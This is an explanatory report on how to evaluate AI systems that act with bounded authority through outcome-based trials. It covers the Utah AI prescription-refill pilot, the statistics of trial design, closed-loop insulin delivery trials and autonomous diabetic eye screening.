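# Outcome-based trials of AI systems that may act on their own within set limits

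## Authority, outcomes and trial designs

Some AI systems now set insulin doses, drive cars, run small shops and change code within limits set in advance, without a person approving each step. An outcome-based trial measures what happens to people, property or money after such a system acts, rather than how well it answers test questions.

A patient with high blood pressure is running out of tablets and requests a refill. One program checks the request against the medical record and tells a doctor that the refill looks safe, and the doctor decides whether to sign. Another program does the same check and sends the refill to the pharmacy without asking a doctor. Both programs could run on the same model and reach the same conclusion about every patient, but only the first program's mistakes have to get past a doctor before they can harm anyone.

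Test scores alone cannot show whether the sending program is fit for its job. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of more than forty experts at the Brookings Institution. They argue that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, cannot replace controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users, because an agentic system can behave differently from one run to the next and its behaviour depends on users and surroundings that a test set leaves out. This is a judgment rather than a measured result, but it is plausible because a benchmark cannot include every real situation, such as a patient forgetting to mention a new drug.

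### The limits of authority

Bounded authority is the set of actions an AI system may take without prior human approval, together with the limits on those actions. It is much more informative to list what a refill program may do, for how long, for whom, when it must stop and who can stop it than to call the program "autonomous". Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic provides an example of each item on this list.

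In Utah, Doctronic's AI system may renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company may not use its exemption from the usual rules to provide anything outside its written proposal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits renewals to 30, 60 or 90 days. New diagnoses, higher-risk medications and drugs that need regular laboratory checks are excluded (Medical Economics, 2026). The system escalates a case, handing it to a person instead of acting on it, when there is a worrying symptom, a possible drug interaction or any other safety flag.

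Being able to stop a system is different from being able to reverse what it has done. Either the state office or the company can end the Utah agreement at any time and for any reason, and Healthesystems reports that a pharmacist can refer any single renewal to a doctor, but neither step can reverse a dose that a patient has already taken. A programmer can often roll back a bad code change within minutes, so an error rate that is tolerable in programming may be too high for prescription renewals.

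These limits affect a trial's results as well as its risks. A program that excludes every difficult patient will have better outcomes than an equally good one that accepts everyone. A program that escalates six requests in ten may make no mistakes on the other four. A fair trial therefore also follows the escalated patients, since some will have gone without tablets while waiting a week for a doctor.

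*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a five-level scale for such systems and defines each level by the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies the scale to refills.

| Level | Role of the user | A refill program at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The doctor does the refill and calls up the program for, say, an interaction check |
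| 2 | Collaborator | Doctor and program divide the queue, and the doctor can take over any case |
| 3 | Consultant | The program works through the request and asks the doctor for direction on dose or duration |
| 4 | Approver | The program does everything except the steps that need a signature or on which it gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The program sends refills; the doctor can read the log and switch the whole system off |

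The essay usefully treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require approval for every step a very capable model takes, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. The essay also distinguishes autonomy (how far the system works without its user) from agency (roughly, what its tools allow it to do), and bounded authority covers both.

The scale describes a refill pilot only loosely, though. Level 4 covers both a program that waits for a signature on every refill and one that sends nine refills in ten and refers the tenth. The difference depends on which actions are consequential enough to need a signature, and the essay lists that among its open questions. The essay's "user" is whoever makes the request, which for a refill is the patient, but the person who can approve it is a doctor the patient may never meet. A level number is a fair first label,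 but it can't replace the list of limits.

### Output, process, surrogate and outcome

A refill program's output is its decision to renew a prescription for 90 days, refuse, or escalate. An outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards, such as a stroke, a fall caused by low blood pressure, or an uneventful year. Many things that fall between the two are easier to count than outcomes.

Process measures describe how the work was done. They include the approval rate, the minutes from request to decision, and the share of cases in which the program asked every question on its checklist. Another is concordance, the share of cases in which the program and a human reviewer reach the same decision. Concordance is cheap and quick to collect, but a case counts as agreement even if the program and the reviewer both miss the same drug interaction. Concordance also doesn't measure how serious the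 disagreements are. If it is 98%, the disagreements in the other 2% of cases could all be trivial, or they could all be ones that would have put someone in hospital.

A surrogate outcome is a quicker or easier measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. For a prescription refill, it might be the share of days on which the patient had tablets in the house, or a blood-pressure reading after three months. The case for using it rests on a causal chain: people who cannot get a timely refill skip doses, and skipped doses raise the risk of stroke or heart attack. Medical Economics carries a quotation to that effect. Any link in the chain can fail; for example, patients may collect their tablets but not take them.

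A more serious failure occurs when patients have a steady supply of the wrong drug. The Utah Medical Board (2026), objecting to the pilot, points out that a refill is also an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. It warns that patients who keep refilling without such a check may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board gives no figures for how often this happens. Still, a program could score very well on days with tablets in the house while slowly harming patients, and a 90-day trial would not catch it.

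The same gap appears wherever an institution acts on a prediction. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) observe that a model may predict outcomes accurately even when there is no evidence that using its scores to allocate resources will improve those outcomes. The effect of a policy is a separate claim, because people and institutions respond to the policy. Mukundan and colleagues also cite the familiar error of using health care spending to measure need, although people with poor access to care spend less at the same level of need.

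Process measures are still useful. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, note that results after an operation have many causes and reveal problems too late for anyone to act on them. They describe a check of the anatomy that surgeons should complete before cutting during keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Video audits found that surgeons achieved it in only 9% to 16% of operations. An auditor can act on that figure at once, without waiting for enough bile duct injuries to analyse statistically. Whether outcomes alone suffice to judge a system is a separate dispute, but a trial that collects only outcomes will often show that something went wrong without identifying the fault.

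Counts of harm also need to be divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as prescriptions issued, miles driven or actions taken. A finding that no patient came to harm is stronger evidence of safety after forty thousand refills than after forty. Its strength also depends on who was checking for harm. Utah's draft agreement requires the company to report adverse health outcomes of which it "becomes aware", a much weaker way to find harm than telephoning every patient.

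### Why a trial of advice does not test action

Suppose that a program is wrong about 4 refills in every 100, and that the doctor who reads its advice catches 3 of the 4. A trial of the advice would show 1 bad refill per 100, but the program acting alone would make 4. A trial of the advice can also make the program look worse than it would be alone. If the doctor rejects 5 sound recommendations per 100 out of general suspicion, 5 patients wait unnecessarily for tablets that the program alone would have approved. The trial's result applies to the combination of program, doctor and workflow, not to the program alone.

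Better record-keeping solves only part of this problem. Trialists can save every recommendation and count how many the doctors overrode, but they can't observe how the overridden decisions would have affected patients. The difference between letting the program advise and letting it act depends on those cases.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, put the human link at the centre of their mathematics. In their model, advice reaches the patient's outcome only through the doctor's decision, and the doctor changes with experience. They split the total effect of advice at time t into two parts:

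total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect compares a doctor who sees the advice for the first time at time t with a doctor who has never seen it. The habituation effect compares a doctor who has had the advice all along with one who is seeing it for the first time. Say the advice prevents 10 mishaps per 1,000 refills among new users, but doctors who have used it for six months approve everything without checking, so 7 of those 10 mishaps are no longer prevented. The total effect is then 3 mishaps prevented per 1,000 refills. Other doctors might start ignoring the alerts, or might learn when to trust the program. Wang and Baiocchi also define the skilling effect, which measures what happens when a doctor loses the advice after long use.

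All of these quantities describe a human making the decision. None of them describes the program deciding by itself, which is a different treatment.

Habituation also affects concordance, because reviewers who grow used to agreeing raise the agreement rate even if the program hasn't changed. Few researchers check for this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which a person made the final decision. Only 51 examined how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it lasted after the advice was withdrawn, and 206 of the 274 took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions. These counts are better read as proportions than as exact totals. An AI tool did the search, screening and first data extraction, and the single human reviewer had to correct its classification of trial design 95 times.

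### The designs

Every design below needs a comparator to measure the system against: usual human practice, another system or no service. The choice of comparator can decide the result. For example, a refill program may do slightly worse than a doctor who answers the same afternoon but far better than a three-week wait for an appointment. Either comparison is honest if the trialists say which one they made.

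In a silent trial, the system makes decisions on live cases, but they are recorded rather than carried out. For refills, the program would work through the clinic's real queue while the doctors handled requests as usual. This exposes crashes, missing records, odd escalation rates and disagreements with the doctors, at almost no risk to patients. It cannot show the outcomes of the program's decisions, because when the program and a doctor disagree, the patient gets the doctor's decision.

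A before-and-after design compares this year's hospital admissions, with the program, to last year's, without it. It is cheap, and sometimes nothing else is possible. But the effects of a bad flu season or a new prescribing guideline will look like effects of the program. Clinics that adopt a program after an unusually bad quarter are also likely to improve anyway, because unusual quarters tend not to repeat.

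Individual randomisation deals with this by assigning patients to the program or the doctor by chance. In a large enough trial the two groups are alike in everything else, measured or not, so a difference in outcomes is evidence that the program caused it. Randomisation does not handle interference well, where one participant's treatment changes another participant's outcome. If the program takes over half of a clinic's refills, the doctors have more time for the other half, so the program improves outcomes in the comparison group too. In trials of advice, a doctor's experience with the advice can also affect the cases they handle without it. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 52 randomised each decision separately, so the same doctor had the advice in some cases and not in others. Their analysis shows that this design gives biased results when such carryover occurs.

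Randomising whole clinics or sites, so that either all of a clinic's patients get the program or none do, keeps the interference inside the group that causes it. But patients of the same clinic resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. The usual correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of patients per clinic and r measures how alike they are. With 20 clinics of 200 patients and an r of only 0.02, the divisor is about 5, so the 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 800 independent ones. This may be part of why just 11 of the 274 trials randomised by clinic or site.

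When managers intend to give every site the program eventually, they can use a stepped-wedge trial. All clinics start with their old practice and switch to the program at randomly drawn dates until every clinic has it. This turns an ordinary roll-out into an experiment, and no clinic is permanently denied the program. However, more clinics use the program late in the trial than early, so the analysts have to separate its effect from other changes over those months. Wang and Baiocchi found two examples of this design, and they propose a variant in which some participants also lose the program at staggered dates, which makes the skilling effect measurable.

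A crossover trial gives each participant both treatments in random order. It needs fewer people than a trial that gives each participant only one, because each person serves as their own comparison. The design suits effects that come and go quickly. It is a poor fit for prescription refills, because a patient left on the wrong dose in the first period may still be affected by it in the second.

Phased release widens the system's authority in steps, each conditional on results from the step before. In the Utah pilot, a doctor first reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then reviews each one soon after it has gone out, and finally reviews only a random sample (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still at its first step after five months of results had been released. Phased release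 limits the damage a bad system can do, but the trial tests only the system's advice until the doctor's review moves to after the renewal is sent, when it starts to test the system's actions. Phased release also has no comparator unless somebody adds one. The condition for moving up a step means little if the people who want to move up can choose it after seeing the results.

### When no harm appears

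Healthesystems reports that Utah's first step covers 250 patients. If a program acted alone on 250 patients and none came to harm, how high could the true rate of harm still be?

Let p be the probability of harm in one case. If the n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in any of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

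(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a program harms none of n patients, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate at about 3/n. For 250 patients, the bound is 1.2% (1.19% when solved exactly), so a flawless record is compatible with harm to about one patient in 84. A program that harms one patient in every thousand would get through 250 patients without an incident 78% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 cases without harm.

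The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm, but the wording "becomes aware" does not guarantee that. It also assumes that cases are independent. If one faulty entry in a drug table affects every patient on a particular tablet, 250 patients who don't take that tablet provide no evidence about the error. Monthly refills for the same forty patients are not independent cases either.

### Not worse by more than a margin

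Developers often claim only that a system is faster or cheaper than a doctor and no less safe, not that it gives better outcomes. A non-inferiority trial tests that claim by checking whether the system is worse than the comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance.

Let a be the share of patients with a bad outcome in the program's group and c the share in the doctors' group, with n₁ and n₂ patients, and let M be the margin. The trial supports non-inferiority if

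(a − c) + 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n₁ + c(1 − c)/n₂ ) < M

The left side is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference, so the program must fall within the margin even on a pessimistic reading of the data.

In an invented trial with 2,000 patients in each group, the bad outcome is a hospital visit related to the medicine within 90 days. There are 80 such visits in the doctors' group (4.0%) and 86 in the program's group (4.3%). The difference is 0.3 percentage points with a standard error of 0.63 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +1.5. Because the upper end is 1.5, the same data would pass the program with a margin of 2 points but fail it with a margin of 1 point. The result of an ordinary significance test would be "no significant difference" whichever margin was chosen, and a reader could easily mistake that for proof of safety.

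The strength of the conclusion depends heavily on the margin. If the base rate is 4%, a margin of 2 percentage points tolerates up to 50% more hospital visits, or 200 more for every 10,000 patients. A stricter margin requires a larger trial. If both true rates are 4%, a trial needs about 6,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 point, and four times as many with a margin of half a point. Failing to record some hospital visits makes a program more likely to pass, because it lowers both groups' measured rates and so shrinks the difference between them. Escalating most patients to doctors also helps a program pass, because its results then mostly reflect the doctors' care.

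The most recent attempt at common standards is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines. For new claims about the effects of AI, it replaces the customary significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005. In the invented trial, a two-sided threshold of 0.005 raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and the upper end of the interval to 2.07 points, so the trial, which had passed at 2 points, narrowly fails. The guidelines also require researchers to name one primary outcome before the start, state whether they are testing superiority or non-inferiority, fix the rules for stopping early, match the unit of randomisation to the likely interference, and use one version of the model throughout. They call for collecting data on harms with the same instruments in both groups.

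*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* addresses trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. It describes itself as a starting point, not a finished standard, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research. It was not written for systems that act alone, but most of it still applies to them, including its template for a properly limited claim. For the invented trial, the claim would be roughly that, among adults on stable blood-pressure treatment at these clinics, assignment to this version of the program changed the rate of medicine-related hospital visits by 0.3 points (95% interval −0.9 to +1.5) over 90 days, compared with renewal by a doctor. Extending the claim to the next version of the program or to patients on blood thinners would require separate evidence.

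## Automated insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin and have to take it for life. Too little insulin raises blood glucose, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much can lower blood glucose so far that the person loses consciousness within hours. An automated insulin delivery system, or closed loop, chooses and delivers many of the doses without anyone approving them. Researchers have compared these systems with ordinary treatment in many randomised trials.

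### The loop and its limits

A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends each reading to a controller, a program on an insulin pump or a phone. The controller predicts future glucose levels from recent readings and the insulin still active in the body, then chooses a dose. The pump delivers the dose under the skin through a thin tube called an infusion set. The cycle repeats every few minutes; MiniMed (2026), a pump manufacturer, gives five minutes for its own system. In some early studies, staff typed the readings into the controller and the doses into the pump, so the review *Diabetes Technology* uses the term "fully-integrated" only for loops in which every step runs automatically.

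In a simplified example, a person's glucose is 170 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and rising. The controller predicts 210 in half an hour, after allowing for insulin already given. The target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by about 50, so closing the gap of 100 would take 2 units. A cautious controller gives only part of that, because a new reading will arrive in five minutes and insulin can't be removed once given. If the controller predicts 60 instead, it stops the pump.

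Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a device with unusually wide authority. The user enters body weight once and then describes each meal as "usual for me", "more" or "less". The device calculates every dose, and the user cannot change or add doses through the pump. The user can move the glucose target only 10 mg/dL up or down from 120. The algorithms also cap the amount of insulin. Two children in the trial had long periods of high glucose even though the device was giving the maximum, and they needed a prescription for a separate long-acting insulin.

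Most commercial systems are "hybrid" closed loops, in which the user enters the grams of carbohydrate in each meal. Meals are difficult to automate because insulin acts slowly, so a controller that waits for glucose to rise responds too late. But *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrate or forget to enter it. Users also have to deal with exercise and broken equipment (Lal, Braune and colleagues, *Fully closed-loop systems*, 2026). Some systems escalate to the user by switching to a limited or manual mode that requires them to step in.

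### Whether the controllers are AI

Many controllers calculate doses from an explicit mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin, and some authors don't call that AI. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) excludes systems that follow fixed rules and neither adapt nor learn. Its search found only seven randomised trials that met the criteria.

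An outcome trial would have the same design whether a neural network or a conventional model-based controller chose the insulin dose, because the body responds to the dose either way. One of the seven trials tested a small neural network built to replace a conventional controller. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original controller's. The results are harder to apply to other AI systems, because an insulin controller takes a few numbers as input and has essentially one action.

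Another of the seven tested software that recommended insulin doses to doctors treating hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. Over five days, these patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses were set by senior specialists. Doctors accepted 98.9% of the recommendations, so the software would probably have achieved a similar result alone, but the 1.1% they refused could have included the dangerous ones.

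### Two pivotal trials

A pivotal trial is the main study that a manufacturer submits to a regulator. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested Control-IQ, a hybrid system from Tandem Diabetes Care, at seven American centres. Russell and colleagues tested the bionic pancreas at 16. Both teams measured time in range (the percentage of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months). A severe low is an episode of low glucose that impairs a person's mind so much that someone else has to help.

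| | Control-IQ (Brown and colleagues) | Bionic pancreas (Russell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 112 with the system, 56 without; ages 14 to 71 | 219 with the system, 107 without; ages 6 to 79 |
| Comparator | Insulin pump and glucose sensor, not linked in a loop | Usual treatment plus a glucose sensor; 30% already had a hybrid loop |
| Duration | 26 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Time in range, system | 61% before, 71% during | 51% before, 65% during |
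| Time in range, comparator | 59% before, 59% during | 51% before, 54% during |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | 11 points (9 to 14) | 11 points (9 to 13) |
| HbA1c difference (95% interval) | −0.33 points (−0.53 to −0.13) | −0.5 points (−0.6 to −0.3) |
| Severe lows, system and comparator | 0 and 0 | 10 and 3 |
| Median share of time automated | 90% | 96% |

An 11-point gain is about 2.6 more hours a day in range. The later result is arguably more impressive, because nearly a third of its comparison group already had some automation. The comparison pumps in the Control-IQ trial could not suspend insulin when a low was coming, though some pumps could by the time the trial was published. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and puts the gain from Control-IQ at 11.75 points, which supports the pivotal trial's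 result.

Neither trial settles much about severe lows. The Control-IQ group had none in about 56 person-years, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5 per 100 person-years. In the bionic pancreas trial, the rates were 17.7 per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 without it. With so few events, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.45 to 6, so the device might halve severe lows or multiply them by six. Russell and colleagues note that both rates are below the 24.1 per 100 person-years in a national registry, which is mildly reassuring, though trial volunteers differ from people in a registry.

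The bionic pancreas trial also included a non-inferiority test on time below 54 mg/dL, with a margin of 1 percentage point. One point is 14 minutes a day, while the median in the comparison group was 0.2%, or about 3 minutes. A device could have increased that time several times over and still passed. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.04 points, so the bionic pancreas would have passed a far stricter test.

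Most of the physical failures were unrelated to the choice of dose. Brown and colleagues recorded 137 device problems, mostly lost connections, in 20,286 days of use. A failed infusion set caused one case of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids when the body lacks insulin. The researchers also found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. As a precaution, they suspended the automation for 33 patients for up to four weeks. No serious harm followed. A trial of the algorithm in simulation might not have exposed a fault like this.

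The bionic pancreas group had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, nearly all of which the medical monitor attributed to infusion sets, while the comparison group had 2. The difference is mostly due to the protocol, which made infusion-set failures reportable only for the bionic pancreas and gave ketone meters only to its users. Glucose sensors recorded both groups in the same way, and they showed that the bionic pancreas group spent less time above 250 mg/dL (a median of 8.5%, against 14.9%).

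### Why small trials can be informative

Time in range suits randomised trials because it is continuous, a machine records it all day, and it responds quickly. In both pivotal trials the difference was visible within the first month. For a measure like this, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × SD² / d²

where SD is the standard deviation between people and d is the difference worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 1.28 to a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Brown and colleagues planned for a difference of 7.5 points and a standard deviation of 12. That gives

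n = 2 × 10.5 × 144 / 56.25 ≈ 54

or 108 people in all. Their own figure was 123, because they put two people on the system for every one in the comparison group, which is slightly less efficient. They then enrolled 168 to give regulators more safety data.

For severe lows, the trial needs a certain number of person-years in each group:

T = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The comparison group in the bionic pancreas trial had 0.108 severe lows per person-year. To detect a halving of that rate, to 0.054, a trial would need about 580 person-years per group, or nearly 1,170 people per group for six months. That is more than twenty times the size needed to detect a modest gain in time in range.

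Even that is optimistic, because the formula treats severe lows as independent. One adult had two of the three severe lows in the comparison group. The same person had two more after switching to the bionic pancreas in an extension study, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*.

A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. These readings measure one person's average very precisely, but they don't reduce the differences between people, which determine how many participants a trial needs. A crossover trial largely removes those differences by comparing each person's results under both treatments. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, researchers randomised 29 adults, one of whom dropped out during the first closed-loop period. Time in range was 10.5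 percentage points higher with closed-loop delivery (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 13.4). That interval is almost as narrow as the one from the Control-IQ trial, which had 168 participants.

### Removing meal entry

The newest trials test whether users can stop entering meals. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had adults with type 1 diabetes use an open-source system for 12 weeks while entering their meals. They then randomised 73 of them to keep entering meals for another 12 weeks or to stop. Time in range at the end was 66% without meal entry and 69% with it, an adjusted difference of −2.2 percentage points (95% interval −6.2 to 1.7).

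Lal and colleagues report that the result met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. It would pass with any margin wider than 6.2 percentage points, or about 90 minutes a day in range, and fail with a narrower one. Whether a loss that large is acceptable in return for no longer counting carbohydrates is up to the person wearing the pump. The design deserves copying because both groups used the same system, so the trial randomised how much authority the system had.

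Commercial systems are at an earlier stage. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a study of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm in which 24 adults went through three consecutive three-week phases, one of them with full meal announcement. Without manual input, their glucose was in range an average of 73.8% of the time, according to MedTech Dive. Insulet, another pump maker, tested its system in 24 people with type 2 diabetes. They averaged 68% with no mealtime doses, which the company describes as a 24% improvement over injections. Insulet tried several versions of the algorithm in that trial and the 68% comes from the final one, so the result needs to be confirmed in new people.

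Larger trials are under way. In 2026, Insulet enrolled the first participant in a randomised trial of up to 350 adults. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* is the protocol for a 26-week trial in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes, with HbA1c as its primary outcome. Closed loops in general already have a fair amount of evidence in type 2 diabetes. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found that closed loops increased time in range by 22 percentage points.

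Authors still disagree about which systems to call "fully closed-loop". Some require only that the user doesn't announce meals, while others require no user input at all. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that the diabetes organisation Breakthrough T1D has led work on a new framework that sets requirements for such systems without prescribing a technology. In January 2026, Lal and colleagues knew of no commercial system that regulators had cleared for use without meal entry, and in November MiniMed still described its own system as investigational.

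### Time in range as a surrogate

Neither pivotal trial lasted long enough to measure damage to the eyes or kidneys, which patients care about. The case for time in range is that more of it means lower average glucose, which means fewer complications years later. HCPLive's *ilet bionic pancreas improves glycemic control time in target range* quotes the director of the diabetes technology programme at the American institute that funded both pivotal trials, who calls tight glucose control the best way to prevent complications.

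Good evidence supports the second link. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a randomised trial published in 1993, intensive insulin treatment lowered HbA1c and greatly reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves over several years. It also roughly tripled episodes of severe low blood sugar.

That side effect reveals a weakness in the surrogate. Time in range mostly measures high glucose, so a system could improve it while causing more severe lows. Of the 11 points gained with Control-IQ, about 10 came from less time above 180 mg/dL and less than 1 from less time below 70. Time in range also doesn't convert into HbA1c at a fixed rate, since the same 11-point gain accompanied a fall of 0.33 in one pivotal trial and 0.5 in the other. But HbA1c is a separate laboratory test and it fell in both trials, so time in range is better supported than most surrogates, though it can't replace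 a count of severe lows.

Pregnancy trials can measure outcomes sooner, because complications in the newborn appear within months. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy*, a 2025 trial, randomised 91 women to a closed loop or standard care. The loop added about three hours a day in the pregnancy target range for glucose, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2025), and the University of Calgary links every extra 72 minutes in range to fewer newborn complications. That link may not be causal, because women with steadier glucose may differ in other ways. The trial is also too small to show much about uncommon complications.

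### When users switch the automation off

People in these trials sometimes turn the automation off, lose the sensor signal or stop using the device. Of the 219 people given a bionic pancreas, 19 stopped using it before the trial ended. The standard way to handle this is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Both pivotal trials used it, and Brown and colleagues kept the data from the weeks when they had suspended the automation.

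Suppose a loop adds 12 points while it is running. The intention-to-treat gain is about 11 points if people run it 90% of the time and 6 if they run it half the time. An analyst who counts only the hours in automation would report 12 in both cases. That number describes the algorithm but is of little use to a clinic deciding whether to offer the device. It may also be too high, since people are likely to switch the loop off during illness or after a fault, and the remaining hours are easier. Russell and colleagues also ran an analysis restricted to time on the device, and it agreed closely with the main one, as expected when automation runs 96% of the time.

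The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that, in a crossover trial of a fully closed loop in 26 people on dialysis, one person had severe low blood sugar during the closed-loop period while the algorithm was not running. The algorithm was therefore not giving insulin at that moment, but the event should still count as a closed-loop event because patients who receive the device also go through hours when it doesn't work.

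Outside trials, people seem to leave the automation on. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, found that 9,451 users kept it on for a median of 94.2% of the time. But they included only users with more than a year of data after starting, so the figure leaves out anyone who stopped using the system within the first year.

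### Blinding and unequal attention

Participants can tell whether their insulin pump adjusts itself, so they know which group they are in. Their expectations can't directly change the sensor readings, and a central laboratory measured HbA1c in both pivotal trials, but knowing their group could still change how they eat or how carefully they watch their glucose. The night-time results from the Control-IQ trial are good evidence that these changes don't explain the benefit. The largest gap was at 5 a.m., when median time in range was 89% with the system and 62% without it, and most participants were presumably asleep. The gain also held steady for six months, whereas enthusiasm for a new device would probably fade.

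In the dialysis trial, the loop added 15.1 points, but people on conventional treatment could not see their sensor readings. Some of that gain may therefore come from seeing one's glucose rather than from automated dosing. Both pivotal trials avoided this problem by letting everyone see their readings.

People with the experimental device also got more attention from staff. In each pivotal trial, they made about 2.6 times as many unscheduled visits per person as the comparison group. With Control-IQ, 65 of the 68 extra visits were for supplies or device problems, so staff were probably not coaching patients on diet, although the subject could easily have come up. The design of the trial by Wilkinson and colleagues best avoids this problem. Everyone had the same pump, algorithm and 12 weeks of practice, so neither group had a new device that needed extra visits.

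## Screening for eye disease and breast cancer

An insulin pump's decision affects the body within hours, but a screening result helps only if the patient then sees a specialist and starts treatment. Researchers have run randomised trials of two screening systems with very different authority. One checks photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes for disease and gives them the result without a clinician looking at the photographs. The other assigns each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) to one or two radiologists, who decide what it shows.

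### An eye result without a clinician

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Fewer than half of American patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

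IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, allows the examination to take place in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs each eye twice. One algorithm flags photographs that are blurred or show the wrong area so that they can be retaken. Another looks for signs of damage, such as tiny haemorrhages, and combines them into a single result. The system recommends that patients with more than mild disease see an eye specialist and that the others return in 12 months. It also sends patients to a specialist if their photographs are still too poor after repeated attempts.

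The system has the most authority when it returns a negative result, because nobody checks that result and the patient may go a year without another examination. A specialist examines patients who follow up a positive result, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in 2018 for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer, rather than the clinician, accepts contractual liability, which is unusual.

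### How accurate the eye system is

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care sites. The staff who operated the AI system had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded these pictures by majority vote. A contractor kept the software locked, and the company had no access to it until the data were final.

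The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Of the 819 people with both a system result and a grade from the reading centre, 198 had more than mild disease:

sensitivity = 173 / 198 = 87.4%

specificity = 556 / 621 = 89.5%

Abràmoff and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate sensitivity at 87.2% (95% interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity at 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7), the latter after correcting for the extra high-risk patients they recruited partway through. They describe the sensitivity as exceeding a target of 85%, but they formally tested only whether it exceeded 75%. Because the interval extends down to 81.8%, the trial doesn't establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. If the system was wrong about all 40 people whose reading-centre grade was missing, sensitivity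 would fall to 80.7%.

For a patient, the risk of having the disease despite a negative result is the more useful number. The system cleared 581 people, of whom 25 (4.3%) had more than mild disease. Most of the missed cases were less dangerous, since the system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina, missing 3 of the 19 cases that a depth scan revealed.

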